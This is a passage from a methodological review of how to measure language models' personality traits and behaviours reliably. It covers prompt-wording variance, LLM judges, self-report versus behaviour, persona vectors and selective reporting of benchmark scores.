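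Studies should report absolute effects alongside the shares of variance. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) reports both effects in percentage points. Across three wordings of the same simulated participant, its main score varied by at most 13.3 points. In all four combinations of model and study, this range was smaller than the range across four participant designs. The comparison slightly favors the designs, because the range of four values tends to be larger than the range of three. Standard deviations would avoid this. For a persona study, the most useful figure is the effect of the persona under each wording separately. For example, the gap between the moderate and high ADHD personas was 15.0, 7.1 and 9.3 points in the three formats. All three formats put the personas in the right order, but a researcher who used only one could misjudge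 the gap by a factor of two.

It helps to decide in advance how small the effect of an irrelevant factor must be to count as negligible. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots respond to users who form one-sided attachments to them, set such a threshold for the effect of which of four characters played the user. The character would count as negligible only if its standard deviation was below 15 percent of the residual standard deviation. It was 19.8 percent, even though the character accounted for only 3.1 percent of the random variance, or about 1.8 percent of the total, compared with 42.8 percent of the total for the factors that should matter. The paper therefore describes the character as a minor source of variance, and notes that four characters are too few for a good estimate.

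### Evidence from newer models

Weatherhead and colleagues' study, published in November 2026, comes closest to a crossed test on recent models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the assigned traits closely on questionnaires, unlike on the trick questions. Across seven runs with four models, the assigned level accounted for 79 to 96 percent of the variance in Big Five scores and 74 to 93 percent of the variance in scores for enjoyment of effortful thinking. For Sonnet 4.6, they crossed two sources of personas with two prompt formats, which described the traits in either numbers or words. The typical gap between the assigned and measured scores was 13 to 15 percent larger with words. The personas were as varied as real people, so extreme contrasts don't explain the high percentages, but the prompts did state the trait levels outright.

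The other three models, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each had a single run with numerical descriptions. Those runs show that the models follow the personas on questionnaires, but not how much the wording matters.

Shao and colleagues tested the effect of wording by giving nine models a second version of the instructions, with the same meaning and answer options. Scores changed relatively little for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini and more for some of the others. The two sets of answers were collected in April and June 2026, so updates to the models may have caused some of the changes. Shao and colleagues did not vary the trait, so their study cannot show how these changes compare with the effect of changing it.

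None of these studies covers the most capable models of late 2026. None varies the instructions and option symbols together with the persona on models above 14 billion parameters, so Schwager and colleagues' most worrying result remains untested on the models that most people use.

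## Checking the score against other scorers and against behaviour

A score that stays stable across rewordings still comes from one method, such as a questionnaire or a judge's ratings of free-text answers. The method is a facet too, so if a study uses only a questionnaire, any peculiarity in how a model fills in questionnaires is counted in the model component, just as the model × variant interaction is in a study with one wording. Psychologists call this shared method variance, because it makes scores from the same method resemble each other more than the traits do.

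Suppose that models' questionnaire scores for caution have a variance of 0.10, of which 0.04 comes from caution and 0.06 from the way each model answers questionnaires. With enough items and wordings, the generalizability coefficient will approach 1. Suppose the same models are also scored on how they handle risky requests, and that caution again contributes 0.04 to the variance and an unrelated method effect contributes 0.06. The two sets of scores will correlate at only 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.40. The questionnaire is reliable, because it would rank the models the same way again, but its validity, the extent to which it measures caution, is poor.

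### Several traits by several methods

Psychologists check for this with a multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations among several traits, each measured by several methods. Scores for the same trait should correlate strongly across methods. They should also correlate more strongly than scores for different traits that share a method. Otherwise the method probably influences the scores more than the traits do.

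Contreras collected data for such a check by giving 25 models his questionnaire about things models do and sending them 20 everyday requests, such as one for restaurant recommendations. He sampled five answers to each request from each model. Three model judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the 2,500 answers on the questionnaire's five traits, and 151 people rated 300 of them. "Responsiveness" means adapting to the user and engaging with the request, and "guardedness" means being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

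| Trait | Questionnaire and people | Questionnaire and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges mostly agree about how the models behave, but the questionnaire scores barely match either group's ratings. Within the questionnaire, deference and guardedness correlate at −0.64, and responsiveness and boldness at −0.63. These pairs of different traits are more strongly correlated than the questionnaire scores and ratings are for any single trait.

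Noise in the human ratings explains only part of the gap. The reliability of people's scores for the models ranged from 0.31 to 0.62, depending on the trait. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities estimates what it would be without noise. This raises the correlation for verbosity from 0.40 to 0.71, but guardedness, the trait people rated most reliably, only moves from −0.14 to −0.18. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. With 25 models, the individual correlations are imprecise, and the interval for verbosity's uncorrected correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70. The average correlation of 0.09 has a narrower interval, from −0.07 to 0.18.

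Even changing the format of the questionnaire's items reordered the models. Contreras also wrote 60 scenarios in which the model had to choose one of four responses. Scores from these scenarios had an average correlation of −0.07 with scores from the agree-or-disagree statements, although he had written both to measure the same tendencies.

### How much the judge matters

Judges add error in the same two ways as prompt variants. A judge who is harsh with every model shifts all the scores, while one who likes a particular model's style more than other judges do also distorts the ranking. Averaging over several judges reduces both effects. In Messing's safety data, disagreement between judges about particular items was the largest component of variance.

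*Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) estimated these components for 13 measures of corporate language. Seven models from different providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored what managers said to analysts in 1,946 earnings calls. All the models received the same texts, definitions and scales, and ran at temperature zero. The texts are the objects of measurement, so the signal is the variance between texts.

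On average, texts accounted for 34.4 percent of the variance and the providers' general harshness or leniency for 33.4 percent. The remaining 32.2 percent came from judges' reactions to particular texts, mixed with noise because each judge scored each text once. For a single judge, these averages imply a generalizability coefficient of 0.344 / (0.344 + 0.322) = 0.52, which matches the average rank correlation between two judges. Averaging all seven helps rankings more than levels:

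| Measure | Variance due to texts | Generalizability coefficient, seven judges | Dependability index, seven judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 74% | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Integrity | 13% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Specificity ratio | 4% | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Average of all 13 | 34.4% | 0.84 | 0.72 |

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of political risk. OpenAI's model gave a score of 0.75 to a call in which Best Buy's managers discussed import tariffs. Qwen gave the same call 0.00, although its written justification mentioned the tariff discussion.

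The specificity ratio had the lowest agreement of all the measures, even though it is precisely defined as the number of names, dates, amounts and similar details divided by the number of words. The models were bad at counting words, with totals from a tenth of the true number to more than twice as many. When Boustanifar and Mansouri substituted the true word counts, the average correlation between judges rose from 0.23 to 0.47. Software should therefore do any counting that a scoring rule requires. Keeping only the cases where both judges in a pair reported at least their usual confidence lowered their average correlation from 0.52 to 0.48.

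The seven judges were inexpensive models chosen in November 2025. Boustanifar and Mansouri repeated three of the measures on 250 calls with OpenAI and Google models from September 2026. The correlation between the two providers' scores rose from 0.37 to 0.61 for the specificity ratio and from 0.68 to 0.73 for the clarity of managers' answers, and stayed at about 0.9 for sentiment. Specificity and clarity scores therefore still depend noticeably on the choice of judge. These figures describe company transcripts, so a study of chatbots' answers would need its own estimates.

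Estimating them cleanly requires every judge to rate every model. Contreras didn't let judges rate models from their own provider. This was a sensible precaution against favouritism, but it left ten of the 25 models with two judges instead of three. If Gemini were harsher than the other judges, Google's models would get higher scores because Gemini hadn't rated them. A researcher can correct for this by estimating how harsh each judge is from the 15 models that all three rated.

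### Errors that judges share

Averaging judges' scores removes only the errors on which the judges differ. As an invented example, suppose several judges rate models for caution, and real differences in caution have a variance of 0.10. All the judges also mistake disclaimers for caution, which adds 0.05, and each judge's own reactions to particular models add 0.15.

| Judges | Generalizability coefficient | Share of variance due to caution |
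|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Like a steady response bias, the shared mistake counts as signal, so the coefficient approaches 1 even though a third of the variance is unrelated to caution. High agreement among judges therefore can't rule out a shared mistake. In the earnings calls, the judges' sentiment scores correlated with each other at 0.85 on average, but their mean score correlated at only 0.29 with a standard measure that counts positive and negative words. The word count is a crude measure of tone and may well be less accurate than the judges, but their agreement with each other doesn't show which is more accurate.

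To find an error that model judges share, their scores have to be compared with those of a scorer unlikely to make it, usually a person. In Contreras's study, the judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with the length of the answers, and people's ratings at 0.44. He takes this to suggest that model judges confuse length with verbosity. But people's verbosity scores had a reliability of only 0.31, and correcting for that raises 0.44 to about 0.79. Most of the gap may therefore come from noise in the human ratings.

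His result for responsiveness is more worrying. Models that described themselves as responsive also got higher ratings from the model judges (0.53), but barely higher ratings from people (0.18). Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not remove the association with the judges' ratings, possibly because the judges and the tested models share an idea of what a good assistant sounds like, which affects both the self-descriptions and the ratings. A researcher who checked the questionnaire only against model judges would have concluded that it worked.

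The evidence for a shared bias is still thin. People's and judges' ratings of responsiveness correlated at 0.59. If a single trait lay behind all three sets of scores, the questionnaire should correlate with people's ratings at no less than about 0.53 × 0.59 = 0.31, and the observed 0.18 could be lower by chance. The questionnaire's correlation with the judges (0.53) is significantly higher (p = 0.04) than its correlation with people (0.18), but only without a correction for testing several traits. Correcting for noise also raises the 0.18 to 0.26. Contreras calls the pattern suggestive. He advises researchers to check judges of abstract traits against human ratings, not against other language-model scores, and this advice doesn't depend on the pattern.

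### From self-reports to choices

The largest differences between methods appear when researchers compare what a model reports about itself with what it does in a task. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models, from Qwen2.5 1.5B to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, questionnaires on the Big Five and on self-regulation. The models then did four tasks adapted from psychology:

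- In a card game, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some would cost it points.
- An association test measured whether it paired names from certain social groups with negative words.
- For factual questions, it stated its confidence in an answer and later stated it again. This gave two measures of honesty, one for overconfidence and one for inconsistency.
- It judged moral dilemmas, then judged them again after a user had expressed the opposite opinion. Changing its answer counted as sycophancy.

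The researchers used studies of people to predict the direction of each relationship between a trait and a task, for example that more agreeable models would be more sycophantic. Only about 24 percent of these relationships were statistically significant, and 52 percent of the significant ones ran in the predicted direction, about what would be expected by chance. Qwen3 235B was the only model whose results matched the human pattern clearly more often than chance, at 82 percent.

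This is weaker evidence against stable traits than it seems, because Han and colleagues fitted the relationships separately for each model. A model's runs differed only in the system prompt, the temperature and random sampling. The analysis therefore tests whether a model is more sycophantic in runs where its self-reported agreeableness is higher. If its agreeableness were perfectly stable, the runs would differ only by noise, and there would be no relationship. A claim that one model is more agreeable than another has to be checked with a correlation across models, like those in the table from Contreras.

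Their persona experiment avoids this problem by changing the self-reports on purpose. Han and colleagues told the models to be agreeable, using three styles of prompt, and tested how well the scores indicated whether a model had received the instruction. Self-reported agreeableness was a strong indicator, with coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4. The coefficients for sycophancy were far smaller, from −0.05 to 0.32, though the effect was statistically significant in at least one style. A persona that greatly changes the questionnaire score may therefore barely change a model's choices. Serapio-García and colleagues did find that test scores predicted the personality in the models' social media posts, but writing in character is more like answering a questionnaire in character than making a decision is.

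### Asking about one specific behaviour

Broad traits predict single behaviours badly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, therefore used narrower questions. They come from the theory of planned behaviour, in which people's intentions towards a specific act predict whether they do it. The researchers asked the model whether it intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, rather than whether it was generally cautious. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

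Kocielnik and colleagues tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the same four kinds of task. Each model answered the questions either earlier in the same conversation as the task or in a separate conversation. The table shows the average within-model correlation between answers and behaviour. It uses the question on attitudes for the honesty task and the question on intentions for the other tasks.

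| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Big Five scores did not predict any of the behaviours, even within the same conversation, where the best correlations for the first three tasks were 0.06 to 0.07. When the models had personas, the scales were about as internally consistent as they are in people but still did not predict behaviour, so unreliable answers can't explain the result.

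The collapse for sycophancy shows that a questionnaire can itself create a correlation between its scores and behaviour. After answering a questionnaire that included questions about a policy of independent judgment, the models almost never gave in to the user's opinion. In a fresh conversation, Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 gave in most of the time. The questions had primed the models to act independently without instructing them to. A researcher who wants to predict behaviour in ordinary use must therefore give the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. With separate conversations, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation across all the tasks.

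On the implicit bias task, a model's stated intention is a bad guide to its behaviour. But the correlations don't establish Kocielnik and colleagues' conclusion that models that intend more strongly to avoid bias go on to show more of it, as sometimes happens in people, which they count as a success for the theory. Each correlation combines runs about two opposing policies, unbiased and intuitive sorting, and scores behaviour by how well it fits the policy in question. A model that always endorses the unbiased policy and always shows the same bias would therefore get a strongly negative correlation, even if its intentions had no effect on its bias. Leaving this task out raises the overall correlation in the same conversation from 0.25 to 0.40.

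Each correlation uses about 54 runs, with 27 settings for each of two policies. If the difference between the policies accounts for most of the correlation, the runs are far from 54 independent cases, and the published confidence intervals are too narrow.

The follow-up narrows the conclusion of *The Personality Illusion*. Self-reports became predictive when the questions were specific rather than broad, so the earlier failure doesn't apply to every kind of self-report. But when the conversations were separate, the answers predicted behaviour in the expected direction mainly for honesty. Kocielnik and colleagues also mention that differences between models in self-reports correlate with differences in behaviour, which could make questionnaires useful for choosing a model. Contreras found hardly any such relationship for four of his five traits, so it probably depends on the questions and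 the tasks.

Behavioural measures also contain noise and method variance. A card game is a single item, and its rules can be phrased in many ways. If a behavioural score has a reliability of 0.50, even a perfect questionnaire can correlate with it at most √0.50 ≈ 0.71. Before concluding that a self-report fails to predict behaviour, a researcher should also estimate the variance components of the behavioural score, using several tasks for the trait and several wordings of each task.

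### Reading traits from internal activations

Some researchers want to avoid the model's answers and look at its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, propose a method called Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation (PVNI). For extraversion, it works as follows:

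1. The model answers open questions three times: as a very outgoing character, as a very reserved one, and under a neutral prompt.
2. Software averages the activations for each condition. The difference between the outgoing and the reserved average is the persona vector, a direction in the space of activations.
3. The software works out how far along this direction the neutral average lies, from 0 at the reserved end to 1 at the outgoing end.
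4. A model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, rates the outgoing and the reserved answers from 0 to 100, and the final score lies the same fraction of the way between the two ratings.

In symbols, the last two steps are

c = (neutral − reserved) · (outgoing − reserved) / |outgoing − reserved|²

score = reserved rating + c × (outgoing rating − reserved rating)

If the ratings are 10 and 90 and c is 0.6, the model scores 10 + 0.6 × 80 = 58.

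Ma and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with ten sets of prompts, comparing PVNI to two questionnaires and a judge's ratings of free-text answers. PVNI had the smallest standard deviation across prompts for every model and trait. For Mistral's extraversion, it was 5.9 points, compared with 14.9 for the longer questionnaire and 24.9 for the judge's ratings.

A reliable ranking depends on how much the models differ as well as on a small standard deviation. The published averages allow a rough calculation of the generalizability coefficient for one set of questions. PVNI has higher coefficients than the judge's ratings on four traits (0.84 to 0.98 against 0.28 to 0.95). Its coefficient is slightly lower on neuroticism (0.80 against 0.85), because its scores for the three models are within 5 points of each other, while the judge's ratings spread over 17. Three models are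 far too few for precise figures, but PVNI's advantage in reliability seems real for most traits and smaller than the standard deviations suggest.

The methods also give different levels for the same trait. For Llama-3-8B's neuroticism, the two questionnaires give 42.5 and 30.6, the judge's ratings 12.1 and PVNI 32.1. The experiment doesn't show which is right, because Ma and colleagues did not compare any of the scores with human ratings or with behaviour in other tasks. They acknowledge that the judge's preferences can affect PVNI's levels and that the directions for different traits may overlap. PVNI also still depends on role-play, since the characters the model plays define both ends of its scale. If the outgoing character writes longer and more excited answers, the persona vector will contain length and excitement along with extraversion.

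A validation study could first test for this overlap. Asking a model for longer answers should barely change its extraversion score, and training it to be more sociable should raise that score more than the scores for other traits. Researchers could also add the persona vector to a model's activations and see whether the model behaves more sociably in tasks not used to construct the vector, with a random vector of the same length as a control. Success would show that the persona vector can influence behaviour, but not that it explains why models differ without this intervention. Showing that would require PVNI scores from a few dozen models to predict how people rate the same models' ordinary conversations, and to do so better than a questionnaire or the length of the answers.

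## Reporting the distribution of scores

An average trait score is a poor guide to how a model answers under any particular wording. The table shows invented scores for two models on a 20-item caution test, scored from 1 to 5, under eight wordings of the instructions. Each model answered every item three times under each wording, so each score is an average of 60 answers. Wordings 7 and 8 are casual and the other six are formal.

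| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| B | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.6 |

A report with only the averages would make the models look identical. A few more numbers show how different they are.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Standard deviation across wordings | 0.08 | 0.53 |
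| Standard deviation between repeats of one prompt | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Lowest and highest wording | 3.4 and 3.6 | 2.6 and 3.9 |
| 95 percent interval for other wordings of these items | 3.44 to 3.56 | 3.05 to 3.95 |
| Wordings under which the model is the more cautious one | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Model A's answers to the same prompt vary more than Model B's, but wording hardly affects its scores. Random sampling alone would give its eight scores a standard deviation of about 0.5/√60 = 0.06, close to the 0.08 in the table. Model B's scores depend much more on the wording. If two researchers each picked a different one of the eight wordings, they would disagree 43 percent of the time about which model is more cautious.

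The intervals cover only these 20 items, and a claim about other items needs the wider intervals described earlier. Model B's scores fall into two groups, averaging 3.78 for formal wordings and 2.65 for casual ones. Those two averages describe the scores better than 3.50 ± 0.45, which is a reason to print or plot the score for every wording.

Averages near the midpoint are especially ambiguous. Suppose three models average 3.0 on the statement "I prefer to wait when I am unsure". Model C always answers 3. Model D answers 5 under half of the wordings and 1 under the rest. Model E answers 1 or 5 at random, even to the same prompt. Only model C is moderate. The two standard deviations distinguish all three models, because model D has a large standard deviation across wordings and model E has a large one between repeats. Whole questionnaires can have the same problem. Contreras cites a 2024 finding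 that one model can return practically opposite personality profiles under paraphrased prompts. Averaging those profiles would produce a moderate personality that the model never showed.

Researchers who report the lowest and highest scores should also report how many wordings they tried, because the gap between the two scores tends to widen with more wordings. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gap is about 2.3 standard deviations with five wordings, 3.1 with ten and 5.0 with 100. The gap between two percentiles doesn't widen in this way, so percentiles are better for comparing studies.

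Publishing several measures of spread also helps readers catch mistakes. Hua and colleagues report that Gemma 2's accuracy across 12 templates had a standard deviation of 0.005 and a range of 0.17 when a judge scored the answers. Twelve numbers with a range of 0.17 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.03, so the range was probably 0.017.

### PERSIST: how much single answers move

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) reports the spread of scores as its main result. Its test, PERSIST, uses the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the 27-item Short Dark Triad, and the researchers collected more than 2 million answers. The main comparison covers 23 open-weight models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The researchers used six others, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.1, only in tests of reasoning. They put the questions in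 250 random orders and used 100 paraphrases of each question, which Qwen3 235B wrote and two of the researchers checked.

For each question, they calculated the standard deviation of a model's answers across runs. Even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. The prompts required a single digit, and at most 0.35 percent of runs contained an invalid answer, so the rigid scoring that Hua and colleagues criticized can't explain the spread.

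A standard deviation of 0.3 is small, equal to that of a model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth. Tosato and colleagues warn that answers two or three standard deviations from the average could appear as sudden shifts in behaviour, but here three standard deviations is only 0.9, less than one step on the scale. Plotting each question separately would show whether a few are far less stable than the rest.

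The figure also describes single questions, whereas a trait score averages the answers to eight to ten questions. With nine questions, the trait score has a standard deviation of 0.3/√9 = 0.1 if the shifts are independent, and 0.3 if the questions all shift together. In the tests of question order, the questions probably shift together to some extent, because the model could see its earlier answers.

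Whether a spread of 0.1 is a problem depends on the size of the trait differences, and Tosato and colleagues don't compare the two. If trait scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 across models, a single run gives a generalizability coefficient of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01) = 0.96. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the coefficient is 0.50. The study's data would allow a similar comparison for personas, since the models also played characters such as a teacher, a Buddhist monk and a person with antisocial personality disorder. The antisocial persona scored clearly lower on the desirable traits and higher on the undesirable ones. Dividing that difference by the spread across wordings would show how well the test distinguishes the personas.

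Letting models reason before answering increased the variability. However, these tests used a temperature of 0.6 and random question orders, so the spread mixes the effects of question order and random sampling.

Tosato and colleagues conclude in their abstract that current language models "lack the architectural foundations for genuine behavioral consistency", but in the paper's conclusion they write "may lack". The evidence doesn't support even the weaker claim very well. All the models share the same basic architecture, so the study couldn't reveal an effect of architecture. Variability also changed a good deal within that architecture. It was lower in larger models, although Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a ceiling effect, since larger models also gave more extreme answers. Keeping the conversation history made answers more variable in models below 50 billion parameters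 and less variable in the four larger ones. The Buddhist persona also reduced variability.

Studies of detailed personas have found much more stable scores. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), six models played patients and filled in a symptom questionnaire 50 times per condition. For five of them, the standard deviation averaged only 2 to 4 percent of the mean, and all 50 answers were identical in 30 percent of item-condition combinations. These runs repeated the same prompt, so they don't contradict the effect of wording in PERSIST.

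The spread can also depend on when in a conversation the researcher measures it and who does the scoring. The simulated patients' scores rose in four of five models during nine neutral exchanges. In the ADHD study by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, the personas' own questionnaire scores changed by at most 0.2 points on average between the 6th and 18th turns. Over the same turns, observers' ratings of the high-symptom persona fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the prompt format, so a single figure for "stability" would hide the disagreement between the two measures.

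### Choosing a summary that fits the use

Reporting scores for many prompts became common in research on accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found that changing only the formatting of prompts with a few solved examples moved LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Formats that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another, so giving every model the same arbitrary format doesn't make a comparison fair. Sclar and colleagues proposed reporting the gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats.

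In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) then called for evaluation with many prompts as standard practice. They collected about 5,000 paraphrased instructions and tested 20 models on 39 tasks, which produced 6.5 million answers. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first under one instruction and ninth under another.

They measured the agreement among all the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every prompt gives the same ranking and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple language tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 harder ones. To compare two prompts, they used Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that both prompts rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Without ties, the share in opposite orders is (1 − tau)/2, so a tau of 0.6 means that one pair in five is reversed. This share is useful in a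 trait study because it shows how often rewording the prompt would reverse a statement like "A is more cautious than B".

Mizrahi and colleagues also report that 15 of 25 tasks had two paraphrases with a negative tau between them, meaning that most pairs of models switched order. This overstates the instability because it is the worst case among many comparisons. Tasks had at least 175 paraphrases on average, which gives more than 15,000 pairs of paraphrases. The average tau over all pairs would be more informative. Some of the instability may also come from the scoring, because the harder tasks required an exact match with the expected text.

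Their most useful proposal is to choose the summary score according to its purpose. A company that will build one fixed prompt into a product needs the score from the best prompt it can find, while a developer who wants to describe a model in general needs the average over prompts. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B reached an accuracy of 0.74 with its best instruction but averaged 0.17, so it might suit the company's product but would be a poor general model.

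Mizrahi and colleagues also combine the two numbers into one score:

combined score = best × (1 − (best − average))

For Falcon, this gives 0.74 × (1 − 0.57) = 0.32. The formula makes no sense for most traits, because it assumes that a high score is good. Reversing a caution scale and renaming it "boldness" should only reverse the ranking of the models, but the combined score would then depend on the least cautious wording instead of the most cautious one. Choosing a measure to suit its purpose still makes sense for traits. A hospital that will use a chatbot with one set of standing instructions needs the chatbot's caution score under those instructions, while a claim about the model in general should be based on the distribution of scores across many sets of instructions.

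### Estimating 100 wordings from a few answers

Running every item under 100 wordings is expensive. PromptEval, the method from *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, runs a small part of the full grid and estimates the rest:

1. Software chooses which combinations of template and question to run, so that every template and every question gets about the same number of answers.
2. A statistical model estimates how much each template helps and how hard each question is. In its basic form, the log-odds of a correct answer are the template's effect minus the question's difficulty.
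3. For each template, the software combines the observed answers with predicted probabilities for the questions it skipped, which gives an estimated accuracy.
4. Sorting the estimates for all the templates gives the distribution and its percentiles.

On MMLU, the knowledge test, this gave accurate percentiles for 100 templates using as many answers as two ordinary evaluations, or 2 percent of the full grid. With 200 questions, that would be 400 answers, four per template. A raw average of four answers could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. The statistical model corrects for how hard those four questions happened to be. It can also use a numerical representation of each template's text to share information between similar templates.

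PromptEval's main assumption is that a template helps or hurts equally on every question, measured in log-odds. Suppose a wording makes a model more cautious about medicines and less cautious about money. If the few items run under that wording are mostly about medicines, PromptEval will overestimate the model's caution score for that wording. Such interactions were large in Hardy and Kim's data, so a trait study should run a few wordings on all the items and compare the results with PromptEval's estimates. The proof that the method converges on the right distribution also requires the statistical model to be correct.

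PromptEval was designed for answers scored right or wrong, but it also suits refusals, since a model either refuses or doesn't. An extension handles any score with fixed limits, such as a rating rescaled to between 0 and 1. This weakens Lior and colleagues' objection about free text, provided that a judge can rate the text. PromptEval's estimates apply only to the pool of templates the researcher supplies.

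The paper treats the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th as what an inexperienced user might get. The last two interpretations are guesses unless the prompt templates resemble what those users write. Neither high nor low trait scores are inherently better, so a report on a trait might just state that the model scores below 2.7 on 5 percent of prompt wordings and above 3.9 on another 5 percent.

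### Measures for traits, which have no right answer

An average can stay the same while many individual answers change. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased factual and mathematical questions, always taking the most likely answer. Paraphrasing usually changed average accuracy by less than 5 points. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, GPT-4.1 got 38.3 percent right with the original wording and 38.4 percent by majority vote over all the wordings. The majority verdict differed from the original verdict on 13.9 percent of the questions, and 29.7 percent received more than one verdict across the wordings.

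Faghih and colleagues describe this instability mainly as switching between right and wrong answers, but they graded the factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Qwen3 1.7B had a mismatch of 21.8 percent on SimpleQA, but its accuracy was only 1.1 percent with the original wording and 0.6 percent by majority vote. At most 1.7 percent of the questions can have switched to or from a correct answer, so nearly all the switches were between a wrong answer and no answer. A trait study should also record refusals separately from neutral answers, because an average can hide the difference between them.

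Five of their measures have possible equivalents for traits:

| Measure of accuracy | Equivalent for a trait |
|---|---|
| Expected: average accuracy over wordings | Average trait score over wordings |
| Strict: share of questions right under every wording | Share of dangerous requests refused under every wording |
| Best-case: share right under at least one wording | Share of dangerous requests refused under at least one wording |
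| Mismatch: original verdict differs from the majority | Answer to the usual wording differs from the most common answer |
| Disagreement: more than one verdict for a question | More than one answer to an item |

The expected score, mismatch and disagreement can be calculated without a right answer, so they work for any trait. Strict and best-case scores need a standard for success, which exists for refusing dangerous requests but not for agreeing with a political statement. Faghih and colleagues interpret best-case accuracy as knowledge that the model has but doesn't always retrieve. That interpretation doesn't work for traits, because a model that agrees with a statement under one wording in ten doesn't have a hidden belief in it.

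Strict scores, like the consistency counts described earlier, fall as the researcher adds wordings, because the model has more chances to give a different answer. If a model refuses a request with a probability of 0.95 under each wording, independently, it refuses under all of them 77 percent of the time with five wordings and 36 percent with 20. A better measure for comparing studies is the chance that two randomly chosen wordings give different answers. If a model agrees under three wordings out of ten and disagrees under seven, 21 of the 45 pairs differ, or 47 percent. On a five-point scale, the average distance between the two answers is better still, because it counts a change from 1 to 5 as larger than a change from 4 to 5.

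PERSIST found that long reasoning made Qwen3 models more variable, whereas Faghih and colleagues found that it made them more consistent. This may be because different chains of reasoning can converge on the right answer to a factual or mathematical question, but a personality item such as "Is sometimes shy, inhibited" has no right answer. The difference in temperature between the studies may also have contributed.

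### The best of ten

A researcher who tries several wordings and publishes only one can produce a false result without inventing any data. Messing simulated this for scores from 1 to 5, with variance components from his ideology ratings. When a developer tried ten configurations and reported the best, the score was on average 0.26 points too high. The calculation is

expected inflation = expected maximum of K random draws × standard deviation between configurations

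where the draws come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For ten draws the expected maximum is 1.54, so the configurations must have had a standard deviation of about 0.17. The same formula gives the inflation for other numbers of attempts:

| Configurations tried | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected inflation | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

Choosing between even two attempts can shift the reported score. For a trait, people may select for either a high or a low score. If a critic published the highest of ten sycophancy scores and a company published the lowest, their results would differ by about 0.52 points on average, although they tested the same model. Messing also cites a re-evaluation of studies in which language models labelled the data, which found that a dishonest researcher could have reversed the direction of 68 percent of the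 statistically significant effects by choosing the configuration.

The 27 in the table comes from a real case. Messing cites work showing that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and published only the best result. He estimates that choosing the best of 27 attempts inflates the score roughly 40 percent more than choosing the best of ten, but his formula gives about 30 percent. The variants were also different models, so some of the best one's advantage may have been real.

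Averaging over prompts and judges leaves a developer less to gain from selection. In the simulation, the prompts were again instructions to the judges, not wordings of the test itself. Using eight prompts instead of one reduced the inflation by only 12 percent, while using three judges instead of one reduced it by 30 percent. Using five prompts and three judges reduced it by 46 percent. Judges mattered more because their general harshness or leniency accounted for 73 percent of the variation that a developer could exploit.

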